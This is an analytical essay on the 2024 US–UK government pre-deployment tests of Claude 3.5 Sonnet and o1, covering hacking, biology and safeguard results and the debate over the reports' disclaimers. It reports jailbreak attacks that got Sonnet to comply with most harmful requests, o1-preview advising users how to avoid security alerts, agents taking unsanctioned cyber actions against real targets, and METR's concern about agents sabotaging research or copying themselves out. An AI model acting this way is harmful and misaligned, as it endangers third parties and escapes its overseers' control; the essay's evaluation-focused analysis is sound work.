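# The limits of the 2024 US–UK government tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

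## What the two governments tested and what they reported

In autumn 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release, a practice known as pre-deployment evaluation. For each model, the institutes published a technical report and a short public summary. They measured skills that could help an attacker, such as hacking and laboratory biology, and for Sonnet they also measured how easily a user could get round the model's refusals. They did not judge whether either model was safe to release. The testers defend that restraint, while outside critics think it left the reports too limited to guide a release decision.

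### The institutes and their access

Both governments announced their institutes in November 2023. The American one was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside the Department of Commerce, and the British one was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On 1 April 2024 the two governments agreed a memorandum on working together. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The tests of late 2024 went further by examining models before their public release.

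Agreements with the developers made that possible. On 29 August 2024, US AISI signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these set up a framework for US AISI to receive major new models from each company before and after release. The institute also planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. The testers therefore depended on the companies' consent, and NIST's announcement mentions no power to delay a release.

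Both bodies have since changed their names, though the old ones remain the clearest for the 2024 tests. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then UK technology secretary, announced that the British body would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name better reflected its focus on AI risks with security implications. On 3 June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced plans to turn US AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would stay within NIST. By the autumn of 2026 the American body had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, adds that it had stopped publishing its research.

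Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their findings four weeks later, on 19 November. (The technical report also gives 10 October as the release date, which is almost certainly a mistake because the model's identifier ends in 20241022.) OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published their findings on 18 December. In both cases, the institutes had shared findings with the developer before the release. Any influence the tests had on either release was therefore private, and the two public summaries do not record what the companies did with the results.

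### How a test ran

Most of the tests set up the model as an agent, meaning that software around the model let it use tools and act in many steps. Hacking tests show the procedure best. Both institutes used Capture the Flag challenges, a competition format in which the organisers hide a "flag", usually a random string of characters, in a target computer system, and players prove that they have broken in by producing the string. In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI describe the loop:

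1. The testing software sends the model a prompt with the task, a description of the available tools and a record of every step so far.
2. The model replies, typically with some reasoning followed by a proposed action, for instance a command to type into a terminal.
3. The software runs the command in a sealed-off virtual environment, adds the output to the record and goes back to the first step.

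The loop ended when the model submitted an answer or ran out of steps. The tools included a command line, a Python interpreter, a file editor and, for hacking tasks, Ghidra, a program for working out what compiled software does. Scoring was mostly automatic. In a Capture the Flag task, for example, an answer was correct if the submitted string matched the flag.

A model's score depends partly on the software around it, called the agent design or scaffold. On one set of hacking tasks, for example, US AISI allowed each model 100 messages per attempt. Every model's solve rate fell significantly when the institute counted only successes within the first 15 messages.

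Elicitation covers all the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. When US AISI gave Sonnet a Python interpreter with packages for handling DNA and protein sequences, the model's accuracy on questions about such sequences rose from well below that of human experts to slightly above it. A test score can only set a lower bound on a model's capability ceiling, which is the most it could do under full elicitation.

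Staff first tried each evaluation on a separate "development set" of tasks, checked the results for faults, and adjusted prompts and environments. They then ran the full set. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain in the second technical report that some problems remained after o1's full run, so staff made further fixes on the development set and ran everything again.

For many tasks, the institutes reported Pass@N, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in N attempts. Sonnet found the flag in two of its ten attempts at Delulu, a challenge that the fastest human team needed 75 minutes to solve. Delulu therefore counts as solved at Pass@10 but contributes only 0.2 to the Pass@1 score, which averages over single attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, or about 89% for p = 0.2 and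 N = 10. The institutes say they allowed repeated attempts because a user can often check quickly whether an operation worked and try again if it did not.

The institutes also gave the same tests to reference models, which were already on the market. For Sonnet these were its own predecessor from June 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1. For o1 they added the upgraded Sonnet. The reasoning is that if a new model does no better than one the public has had for months, it probably adds little to what an attacker can already get. The institutes warned against reading the comparisons as a ranking, partly because an agent design may suit one model better than another.

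### The results by domain

The first round covered biology, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and safeguards. The second round covered all of these except safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests. US AISI published results in every domain, while UK AISI chose not to publish its biology findings for either model. Experts from the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and other federal agencies helped US AISI in the second round. The table gives the main scores from the two technical reports, with the best reference model in brackets.

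| Test | Run by | Sonnet | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench, 40 hacking tasks (Pass@10) | US AISI | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK hacking tasks, non-expert level (Pass@10) | UK AISI | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| UK hacking tasks, apprentice level (Pass@10) | UK AISI | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| MLAgentBench, machine-learning tasks (average score) | US AISI | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering tasks (success rate) | UK AISI | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
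| General reasoning tasks (success rate) | UK AISI | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The percentages can be used to compare models within one round, but they are harder to compare between rounds because the institutes changed some of the settings. On MLAgentBench, for instance, US AISI went from five attempts of up to 60 messages each to ten attempts of up to 100.

**Cyber capabilities.** Cybench is a public benchmark of 40 challenges from four professional-level hacking competitions. Sonnet solved 13 and the best reference model solved 14, a difference well within measurement error. o1 solved 18. It solved every challenge that any reference model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did. US AISI and UK AISI's public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, reports that o1 generally performed about as well as the reference models, except in cryptography.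 However, the standard error on each Pass@10 figure was about eight percentage points.

UK AISI used 47 challenges, including 32 that its own and outside experts wrote privately. Reviewers graded each challenge by the skill it requires, on a scale that starts with technical non-expert (such as a software engineer with little knowledge of security) and apprentice (one to three years of professional experience) and ends at a well-resourced nation state. Most of the tasks were at the two lowest levels, and none was above the level of a single expert. The Sonnet round had 14 apprentice-level tasks, so the gap between 36% and 29% amounts to one task. The published apprentice-level figures for o1 differ. The results chapter and the public summary give 36%, while the opening summary of the cyber part gives 46%.

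UK AISI staff also gave Sonnet hints on three tasks it had failed, and sometimes corrected its course, to find out how much help it needed. On one task Sonnet consistently found two of the three weaknesses but could not exploit the third, cryptographic one, even with extra hints. On another it failed to write a working exploit even after staff supplied the correct strategy and skeleton code. On the last it drew up a correct plan for attacking a network but could not carry it out.

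**Biology.** US AISI used five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice benchmark on practical research tasks such as planning a cloning experiment or troubleshooting a laboratory protocol. The benchmark includes scores from PhD-level experts. Sonnet did significantly worse than the experts on cloning, protocols and reading figures, about as well on tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences when it had the Python tools. o1 seemed weaker than the experts on everything except tables, although it came close on sequences with tools. When US AISI asked each cloning question 20 times and took the most frequent answer, o1 matched the experts on cloning as well. US AISI also rewrote some sequence questions so that the model had to produce the answer itself. Accuracy generally dropped, which suggests that the models got part of their multiple-choice score by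 eliminating wrong options.

Answering questions is different from helping a person in a laboratory. An uplift study would come closer to measuring that help, since it compares how well people do a task with and without AI. The institutes ran no uplift studies in either round, though US AISI recommended them as future work.

**Software and AI development.** In each of the nine MLAgentBench tasks that US AISI used, the agent had to improve a machine-learning program, such as one that identifies marine animals in undersea photographs. A score of 0% matches the starting program, and 100% matches the best human result. Sonnet's average was higher than its predecessor's, but the difference was not statistically significant, and o1 was level with the best reference models. UK AISI built its own suite of tasks, just over half of which it adapted from METR, a research organisation that measures what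 AI agents can do. Most of the tasks, such as repairing a broken server or debugging a small software library, would take a human expert less than an hour. On the software engineering tasks, o1 scored 17 points below Sonnet. Some of that gap may be because the early version of o1 had trouble calling tools.

**Safeguards** are the measures that make a model refuse or block harmful requests, such as a request for help breaking into somebody's computer. Users get around them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into answering anyway. Without a jailbreak, 98% of Sonnet's responses to harmful requests received the lowest score on US AISI's five-point scale of helpfulness. US AISI broke down the results by score for four jailbreaks, and under each of them at least half of the responses scored four or five. UK AISI reused an attack that it had written for the previous Sonnet,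 without changing it. The upgraded model complied with 77.8% of the harmful requests on a single try and with 97.8% when the attacker had five tries. A second attack, which targets agents, raised compliance on a set of harmful multi-step tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%.

UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person from getting answers to malicious requests. This is the firmest judgement in either report, but it gives only limited reason to oppose release, because the institutes found it consistent with earlier research on other public AI systems.

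The dispute is about the caveats the institutes attached to these results. The institutes had access for only a limited period and tested pre-release versions (checkpoints) of both models, which may differ from what the public later received. They expected ordinary users to find techniques that would get more out of the models than the testers had, and UK AISI wrote that it could not assess o1's capability ceiling. Neither report contains a threshold judgement, which is a finding on whether a model has reached a level of capability or risk fixed in advance. Both include a disclaimer that readers should not take the results as an indication of whether the model is safe to release.

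## The testers' case: a partial measurement and no verdict on safety

Both technical reports open with a disclaimer, section 1.1, before the methods and results. The institutes wrote it for the Sonnet report and reused most of it in the o1 report a month later.

### The clauses of section 1.1

The dispute is mainly about one clause in the Sonnet report, where US AISI and UK AISI write that nobody should interpret the results as an indication of whether a system, or any part of it, is "safe or appropriate for release". Whether a model is safe depends on its likely effects, while whether a release is appropriate also depends on how the developer means to release it and to whom. Because the clause covers parts of a system, the institutes also decline to vouch for Sonnet's safeguards considered separately.

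The clause fits the rest of the section better if it means only that the results do not settle whether a model is safe to release. Taken literally, it goes too far, because UK AISI's attack got Sonnet to comply with almost every harmful request, which is surely some indication of how safe its refusals were.

The institutes also call the findings preliminary and the range of domains narrow. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) sets out a broader agenda that includes chemistry, effects on society, and the ability of AI systems to persuade or deceive people. Neither joint report has results on any of these.

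The clause with the most substance concerns risk. The institutes write that assessing the magnitude and probability of risks requires a range of factors that they did not cover. They do not list the factors, but a rough formula helps to see the gap. For one type of attack, the expected extra harm from releasing a model is about

n × Δp × h

where n is the number of attempts, Δp is the amount by which the model raises each attempt's chance of success, and h is the harm done by a success. The tests bear only on Δp, and only indirectly, since the institutes measured what a model could do and not what an attacker could do with it. The other two quantities depend on the world outside the model. In UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, the institute's chair made the same point in general terms, writing that many risks would come from deploying a model in a given context. The effect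 can also run the other way. As US AISI and UK AISI note in the o1 report, a model that finds software weaknesses automatically helps attackers, but it also helps developers to fix their products.

*Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, US AISI and UK AISI's public summary of the first round, applies this reasoning to safeguards. Developers have other ways to prevent misuse, so jailbreak results cannot determine a model's risks on their own. It adds that what counts as a harmful request is often subjective and that US and UK approaches differ. Without a shared definition, the two governments would have struggled to agree on a verdict about safeguards in any case.

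The institutes also restrict the comparisons with reference models to scientific interpretation and research. One reason is that every model got the same number of attempts and messages, although a user could often improve a model's results by paying for more. Another is that, in the Sonnet round, the institutes deliberately tuned their agents mainly for the two versions of Sonnet. They wanted a conservative estimate that was unlikely to miss a real advance in potentially harmful skills, and they accepted that some differences between models might be arbitrary as a result. That is a sensible choice for a safety test. But the main finding in the public summary of the second round, that o1 performed largely on par with the reference models, relies on a comparison of the kind the institutes had written could not reliably rank capabilities.

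The two disclaimers differ in a few places, and so do the passages on method that follow them.

| Point | Sonnet report | o1 report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening clause | Results do not indicate safety or fitness for release | The institutes tested a pre-release version |
| Range of tests | Capabilities and safeguards in a "narrow" set of domains | Capabilities in a "specific" set of domains |
| Known faults of the tested version | None listed | Incomplete mitigations, trouble with tool calls and output formatting |
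| Other versions of the model | Findings may differ | Findings may differ, and the institutes make no claims about them |
| Tests after release | Planned, and more extensive | No plan stated |

The o1 report describes the faults in a separate section, 1.1.1, headed "Limitations to Results". This section is more useful than the general disclaimer because it indicates the probable direction of the error. The statement that an updated model "may yield different findings" could mean better or worse results, but here the institutes say that a version of o1 with better tool use might score higher on many of the tests. They end the section by saying that they make no claims about other versions of o1. Read strictly, that includes the version released to the public, since the tested one lacked the full set of mitigations (measures to reduce harmful behaviour) planned for release.

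The o1 report includes no plan for later tests, which slightly weakens the testers' case. In the Sonnet report, they could defend a partial result because they planned a fuller examination of the released model. In the o1 report, they say only that longer and better-resourced evaluations would allow clearer conclusions. They give no reason for the change, although they still promise in both public summaries to expand the methods in further exercises.

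The two public web summaries describe the findings as preliminary and mention the limits on time and resources, but neither repeats the clause in the technical reports in which the testers decline to give a verdict on safety or release.

### Why the institutes gave no verdict

The British government had ruled out safety verdicts from its new institute a year before the tests. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), stated that the institute would not be a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe", and would not be responsible for release decisions. DSIT's scientific reason was that evaluations might fail to find the limits of a model's capabilities or to establish that safeguards work. It still expected evaluations to help companies and governments make better-informed decisions and to serve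 as an early warning system.

In February 2024 UK AISI repeated all this, called itself a "secondary check" and added that it gave developers feedback without any warranty of accuracy. In May, its *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) reported results for five models that were already public, identified only by colour names. This time the disclaimer covered both verdicts, and the institute offered no assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe". These disclaimers came before the Sonnet and o1 tests, so the testers did not devise them to avoid an awkward result on either model. Still, it is odd for an early warning system never to call anything unsafe, and the May wording leaves it unclear what a public warning would look like.

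The American institute had a similar brief. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, spoke in July 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. In the transcript, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (CSIS, 2024), she says her institute is not a regulator because frontier models are so new and change so fast that it has to be nimble. She agrees with her host that it identifies best practice without ordering companies to follow it. But she also wants the government to help citizens trust that the models companies release are safe, which is hard to do with test results that people are not supposed to read as a sign of safety.

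The agreements with the developers fit the same brief. NIST said they covered access, feedback, and joint research on evaluating and reducing risks, and it presented the work as an extension of its long practice in measurement science. Of the three, the feedback is closest to a judgement, and it goes to the company.

Access depended on the companies' consent, so a developer that expected a public fail could have declined the next test. The institutes do not give this reason in their disclaimers, and it is weaker than the other reasons because it explains why testers might prefer to withhold a verdict without showing that they should.

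UK AISI gave its fullest account of the scientific reasons in UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which came out on 24 October 2024, two days after Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet. It called the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to work as certification, by which it meant confident assurance that a particular system is safe. Several gaps lay behind that judgement:

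- Evaluators could not say how much of a model's capability they had drawn out. UK AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to be near the ceiling that a well-motivated actor could reach.
- Automated tests do not mirror real use, so nobody should draw strong claims from them alone.
- Without detailed models of how a given skill leads to harm, evaluators cannot turn scores into assessments of risk. UK AISI had started on such models, and on capability thresholds to go with them. (Whether a cruder threshold was already within reach is a separate question.)
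- Good tests need more access than a finished product gives. UK AISI wanted a version of the model trained only to be helpful, the ability to switch safeguards off, and the ability to train the model further.

The post also partly explains how an institute that gives no verdicts can still raise an alarm. UK AISI described three tiers of testing, starting with automated tests that take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the findings are concerning or surprising, staff move to a second tier of manual testing, with prompts and attacks written for the specific model, which takes another one to two weeks. The third tier is full expert testing, which can include uplift studies and may last several weeks. At each step, the institute decides how closely to look next based on whether it judges a result worrying. UK AISI presented the tiers as a work in progress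 and did not yet know how often a clean result in a quicker tier would hide a problem that a more intensive tier would catch.

That last uncertainty is the best reason to worry that a government pass would have misled the public. Test scores are only lower bounds, so a pass would have rested on low scores that better elicitation might have raised, but the public would have seen it as proof of safety. The uncertainty is a much weaker reason to withhold a warning, because a dangerous skill that testers have observed exists even if they missed others.

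### The argument in steps

Put together, the testers' reasons make an argument of this form:

1. To call a model safe to release, a tester needs an upper bound on what the model can do and an estimate of how often, and how badly, people would misuse it.
2. The 2024 tests gave lower bounds, in a few domains, for versions that the developers could still change.
3. No agreed method existed for turning such scores into a judgement of risk.
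4. The public would have taken a government judgement for a certificate, and neither institute had the authority to issue one.
5. The institutes were therefore right to give no verdict.
6. Independent scores are useful to developers, governments and other testers even when they settle nothing.
7. The institutes were therefore right to publish the scores together with their limits.

The first half of the testers' case is hard to fault when a model passes. Step 3 is the most open to challenge, because a tester can judge a model against a fixed level of capability without estimating the whole risk.

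The case for publishing depends on step 6, and critics reply that scores without a verdict are too little to base a release decision on. UK AISI's October post lists four intended benefits: an outside check on companies' claims, feedback that improves safeguards, progress in the science of evaluation, and governments that understand what is coming. The published reports help the science most, since other researchers can copy or criticize the methods. Anthropic and OpenAI received their feedback privately and would have received it without publication. The outside check depends most on publication, but a short, narrow test can check only a few of the companies' claims.

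Anyone who accepts the testers' argument must also accept that the tests' limits should be reported alongside the scores. The two public summaries did not include the most important limit with the scores. Neither the institutes nor the developers may later cite the tests as evidence that Sonnet or o1 was safe. The testers must also accept that the companies released both models on their own responsibility, with a government measurement as one input among others. UK AISI described evaluations as a key tool for people deciding whether a system's protections are sufficient, so it could not also hold that its scores had no bearing on a release.

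The testers' obligations change with time, because better methods would remove the scientific objection to giving a verdict on safety. The only remaining objection would be that neither body is a regulator, and governments could change that if they chose to.

### The position since 2024

The arrangement with the companies stayed voluntary, and OpenAI still used that word for its agreements with both institutes after the American one had become CAISI. OpenAI credited them with practical security improvements and gave joint attempts to break its safeguards against biological misuse as one example. UK AISI says on its website that its early access to models helps support companies' "safety-related decisions". This ties the testing more closely to release decisions than anything in the 2024 disclaimers does, though an institute can support a decision and still disclaim responsibility for it.

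UK AISI's published findings have also become more pointed. On 28 September 2026 the institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach their victims through software they depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This public warning about a named model answers part of the question that the May 2024 wording left open. It still compares the model with earlier ones, as in 2024, and does not rule on whether the model should be released.

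Whether officials in either country have formally defended, revised or dropped the 2024 wording remains unclear.

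## The critics' case: too thin to guide a release

The institutes asked the scientific community for feedback in both public summaries, but few people outside the two governments responded publicly. Only one published critique seems to deal directly with either report. It is a short, undated piece on the Sonnet results by the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group that wanted more oversight of AI developers. Other writers made related complaints between December 2024 and June 2025, but these were about the companies' own reports or the general practice of testing a model just before release.

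Nobody seems to have written explicitly that the two government reports were too thin to guide a release. The case for that view has to come from what the institutes and the developers published, when they published it and what they left out, and it is stronger than anything the critics wrote.

### The Center for AI Policy on the Sonnet report

The Center focused on two of the four domains, biology and safeguards. It noted that Sonnet, with bioinformatics tools, matched and at times beat human experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences, and argued that this skill could help people engineer harmful organisms. It also noted that publicly available jailbreaks had worked in most cases, and called dangerous capabilities and weak safety mechanisms "a terrible combination". In any other industry, it argued, a company whose key product failed key safety tests would recall the product, delay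 the next version and either change its approach to safety or spend more on it.

The Center took the findings seriously enough to want action, and it complained that nobody had to act on them. It never called the report thin. It argued that the limits on time and resources made the results more worrying, since ordinary users would probably find more ways around the safeguards than the testers had. It also asked what risks less careful companies might be creating, given Anthropic's reputation for caution.

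One weakness of the recall analogy is that a product can fail a safety test only if someone has set a pass mark, and the institutes set none. They expressly declined to give a verdict, and the Center gave one anyway without discussing the clause in which they declined. The Center also read the biology results selectively, because Sonnet beat the experts only on the sequence questions. Its argument about safeguards is stronger, but other companies' models had the same weakness, so a consistent recall would have had to cover much of the market.

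At minimum, the Center demanded that Congress formally authorise US AISI and empower it to keep studying advanced models and supporting safety standards. That would have given the institute a firmer legal footing but no power to delay a release. The Center's argument supports a law on releases rather than a longer or fuller report.

### Criticism of the companies' own reports

Zvi Mowshowitz published the blog post *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* around 13 December 2024, a few days before the institutes reported on o1. A system card is a developer's description of its own safety tests of a model. Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI had run many of the tests in the card on an earlier checkpoint than the one it released, and had not made this clear.

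He had no government findings to discuss. He did write that he hoped both institutes had got "a full crack at the released version of o1", and that it would be very bad if they had not. Days later the institutes disclosed that they had tested an early version with known faults. By Mowshowitz's standard the government tests fell short, although he set the standard before he could read the results. (How much the difference between versions mattered is a separate question.)

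Like the testers, Mowshowitz said that a lower bound on what a model can do does not show that the model is safe. He asked how a developer should decide whether to release a model with only that lower bound, but he did not offer an answer.

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, made a broader complaint about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He argued that the companies published test results and concluded that their models were not too dangerous, but mostly did not explain how the results supported that conclusion. For example, OpenAI's o3 did well on one biology test and matched or beat human experts on three others, and OpenAI did not explain why it still thought o3 lacked dangerous biological capabilities.

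Most of this does not apply to the government reports, since the institutes never claimed that either model was safe. Stein-Perlman's request that companies state which results would change their minds does apply, because the institutes never wrote which scores would have worried them. He also doubted that such tests do much to inform governments. If he is right, this weakens the testers' claim that scores are useful even when inconclusive, because governments are one of the main groups they would help. He offered this doubt as an impression, though, and did not argue for it.

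### Gaps in the published record

The institutes published their Sonnet findings 28 days after the model's release and their o1 findings 13 days after, so nobody outside the companies and the two governments could use the reports to judge the models before their release.

Testing does not seem to explain the whole delay. In both reports, US AISI and UK AISI list preparing a report among the steps staff took during the access period, before release. Taken literally, this means some written account already existed on release day. The remaining weeks probably went to editing and clearance by the two governments.

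Findings from other outside testers came out sooner. OpenAI's system card, published the same day as o1, included findings from METR and from Apollo Research, which tests whether models will scheme to reach a goal. Those findings were short, whereas the institutes published more than thirty pages on o1. Still, the institutes could have met most of this objection by publishing a page of main results on release day and the full report later.

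The delay matters less than it would for a product its maker can't take back, because Anthropic and OpenAI offered the models as online services and could restrict or withdraw them at any time. A report that came too late to guide a model's release could still help its developer decide whether to keep offering it.

The institutes also don't say how many days of access they had, referring in both reports only to a "limited period of access." The reports are otherwise detailed. For the o1 round, the institutes give every model's success rate on each Cybench task, and even the 180-second limit on terminal commands. Readers can see that, of the three cryptography challenges only o1 solved, it solved one in all ten attempts and another in only one of ten.

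Outside researchers could repeat much of this, but they can't reconstruct how much time the staff had to improve their agents. The length of access would have been the best clue. In October 2024, UK AISI published typical durations for its tiers of testing, so a reader who knew the number of days of access could have worked out roughly which tier was feasible.

The institutes do not explain why they left out the number of days of access. A company might want to keep its launch schedule private, but both models had launched by the time of publication. Days of access are a crude measure of effort, since staff can build and rehearse their tests beforehand. Even so, the institutes could have stated the figure in one sentence.

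The most serious omission is in biology. In both rounds UK AISI wrote that it was not publishing its biology findings "at this time", so the public evidence on biology comes from US AISI alone. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results are for Anthropic model* (2024), a regulatory news service's summary, noted the omission on the day the Sonnet results were published. A mistake in biology would arguably kill more people than one in any other domain, and readers cannot tell whether the British findings were reassuring or worrying.

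The findings were probably withheld because they were too sensitive to publish. Details of how a model helps with dangerous biology could help someone cause harm, and even a ranking would show that person which model to use. This is a good reason to keep the tests private, but a weaker reason to withhold every result, because UK AISI published cyber scores without publishing most of its private tasks, and US AISI published a comparison of models on biology questions in the same report.

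UK AISI was at least consistent in withholding its biology findings on both models. If it published such findings only when they were harmless, withholding them would suggest to attackers, as well as the public, that a model was dangerous. Withholding both sets avoided that signal, but UK AISI also gave up the chance to alert the public to any danger it had found.

UK AISI has since published pooled results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released between 2022 and October 2025, a period that includes both Sonnet and o1. The report's stated goal is to show the trajectory of AI progress. Trends help governments plan, but they cannot guide the release of a model that has already been on the market for a year.

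The cyber sections of the o1 report also leave out the opinions of the experts who reviewed the models' hacking attempts. Specialists from US AISI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect American networks, read transcripts of the models' attempts at Cybench. They gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the tasks were, and on what the models' strengths and weaknesses might mean for real operations. These opinions would have helped readers more than most of the scores, because they come closest to connecting a score with an actual attack. US AISI calls for more challenging and realistic tests in its proposals for future work, which may reflect the reviewers' opinions, but it attributes nothing to them.

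The agencies had a plausible reason to say little about real operations, since their views might reveal what they know or fear. That reason hardly applies to how difficult and realistic Cybench is, because its challenges come from public competitions.

UK AISI reported one observation about o1 that bears directly on how an attacker might use it, but inferred it from tests of a different model, o1-preview. In additional testing, o1-preview warned users when a technique it had recommended might set off security alerts, and advised them on how to avoid that. The institute judged that o1 could probably do the same, because it did better than o1-preview on automated tasks in network operations.

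The institutes can reply to these criticisms that publication was itself new. UK AISI wrote in October 2024 that it had already conducted several pre-deployment tests, but the results it had published that May did not name the models. According to MLex, the Sonnet publication was the first time the two institutes had shared results of parallel pre-deployment tests. Publishing also took some courage, because the institutes named a company's model and showed its refusals failing under attack when their next test depended on that company's consent. The two bodies have since changed their names but have continued to publish jointly. In a later assessment, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed leading American models in hacking skills.

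### What the developers received and did

The institutes write that they shared "initial findings" with Anthropic and OpenAI before release, so the companies learned of them sooner than the public did. This is the best answer to the complaint about dates, because the companies made the release decisions. But the institutes do not say when the findings arrived, and a company can do much more about bad news three weeks before a launch than the day before.

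The institutes also do not say what they recommended, if anything, or how the companies responded. US AISI had planned to suggest safety improvements under its agreements, so readers had some reason to expect an account of them. There is no public sign that the tests led to a delay, a restriction or a fix. Extra mitigations were planned for the released o1, but the institutes do not present them as a response to their findings.

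The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) devotes one sentence to the government tests, stating that the two institutes had evaluated a version of o1 and that the evaluations were "not included in this report". OpenAI thus gained some of the credit of an official test without reporting what the testers found. The company had no general objection to publishing outsiders' results, since it published METR's and Apollo's.

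The governments had not yet published their results, so OpenAI may have left them out because it was not free to publish them first. The omission also fits the institutes' wishes in one respect, because a company that does not report the results cannot present them as proof of safety. But OpenAI has since added a passage to the web version of the card identifying the checkpoints it tested, without changing the sentence about the government tests.

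The government results might have had no effect on o1's release, because OpenAI's rule for releases relied on the company's own ratings. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, allowed it to deploy only models that it rated "medium" or below after mitigations. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI rated o1 medium on persuasion and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low on hacking and autonomous action, so the model qualified for release. The scorecard in o1's system card gives the institutes no formal part in the ratings. OpenAI could have revised a rating if the institutes had found something alarming, but its agreement with US AISI was not legally binding.

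The institutes found o1 roughly level with models already on the market, which gave OpenAI little reason to reconsider the release. The lack of any visible effect is therefore only weak evidence that the process failed, but it is no evidence that the process would have worked on a more dangerous model, because neither release tested that. OpenAI later credited the institutes with security improvements, but this does not change the conclusion, because the example it gave concerned safeguards, which the o1 round did not cover.

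### Whether testing just before release comes too late

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published on 17 January 2025, a month after the o1 report, argued that tests like these come at the wrong moment. That objection would apply even to a complete report that arrived on time. The piece does not discuss the Sonnet or o1 results, but it names UK AISI, Apollo Research and METR itself among the outside testers whose past work had focused on the period before release.

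METR argues that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, unlike cars and medicines, which are tested before sale because they mainly endanger customers. Outsiders could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or AI agents that the company has put to work could pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying themselves to outside computers. Testing that starts after internal use has begun may come too late to prevent these harms. METR points out that researchers who study dangerous pathogens must take strong security measures long before anyone deploys a technology based on their work.

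METR adds that releasing a model or using it internally is easier to reverse than training it. A company can take the model off the market and tell its staff to stop using it, but thieves can still try to steal the weights (the numbers that make up the model). On this view, the decision to train a model deserves at least as much scrutiny as the decision to release it.

METR therefore wants developers to forecast what a model will be able to do before they train it, and to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also asks for better security and monitoring, more openness about unreleased models and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It still considers tests before release probably necessary, but insufficient.

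The argument applies more strongly to some of the 2024 results than to others. The hacking and biology tests mainly concern what outsiders could do with a model, so the weeks before release are a reasonable time to run them. The tests of software and AI development also measure what a model can do for its own developer. Anthropic and OpenAI could use their models for such work before the public could, and perhaps before the institutes had access, so those scores were less timely. Neither joint report covers the security of the model's weights or the developer's internal monitoring.

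The danger was probably small for Sonnet and o1, since both performed much like models that anyone could already use. METR worries about more powerful systems, and its main objection is to the testing arrangement that governments were building. US AISI's agreements allowed earlier tests but did not require them, so a company could comply fully and still hand over a model only after its own staff had used it for months.

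METR made the point again on 27 February 2025, in a post on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 that Longterm Wiki reproduces in part. It wrote that its tentative conclusion about the model came mainly from its general understanding of current AI systems. Its own tests and the results OpenAI had shared could not rule out all large-scale risks, partly because tests before release do not address internal use. Even for an experienced tester, then, the scores from a single round added only a little to what it already believed.

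UK AISI has since reported an incident that makes METR's concern more concrete. During a routine cyber evaluation run by professional testers, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations.

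## Did short access and modest effort hide what the models could do?

Short access and modest effort almost certainly hid some of what the models could do, and the institutes expected this. How much the tests missed is harder to establish, because nobody can measure a capability that no test has brought out. But the institutes varied some settings, such as the number of attempts and steps, and those comparisons give a rough idea of what more effort would have found. Extra attempts helped almost everywhere, and extra steps helped o1 but not Sonnet. More effort could hardly have changed the finding on Sonnet's safeguards.

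### How staff used the time

The work before release was mostly fixing faults. Staff checked their own set-up for faults before each full run. In the Sonnet round, US AISI and UK AISI found a few more bugs while reviewing the results and corrected them in the affected tasks.

A repair only removes an obstacle that the testers created themselves, such as a tool that crashes. The institutes did much less of the rest of elicitation. In the o1 report, UK AISI wrote that it had fixed serious errors in its software and reasoning agent but had not otherwise adjusted the agent to raise scores. It had looked for those errors by running the development tasks on Sonnet and GPT-4o. (Both institutes did make some general changes to cope with o1's trouble in calling tools.)

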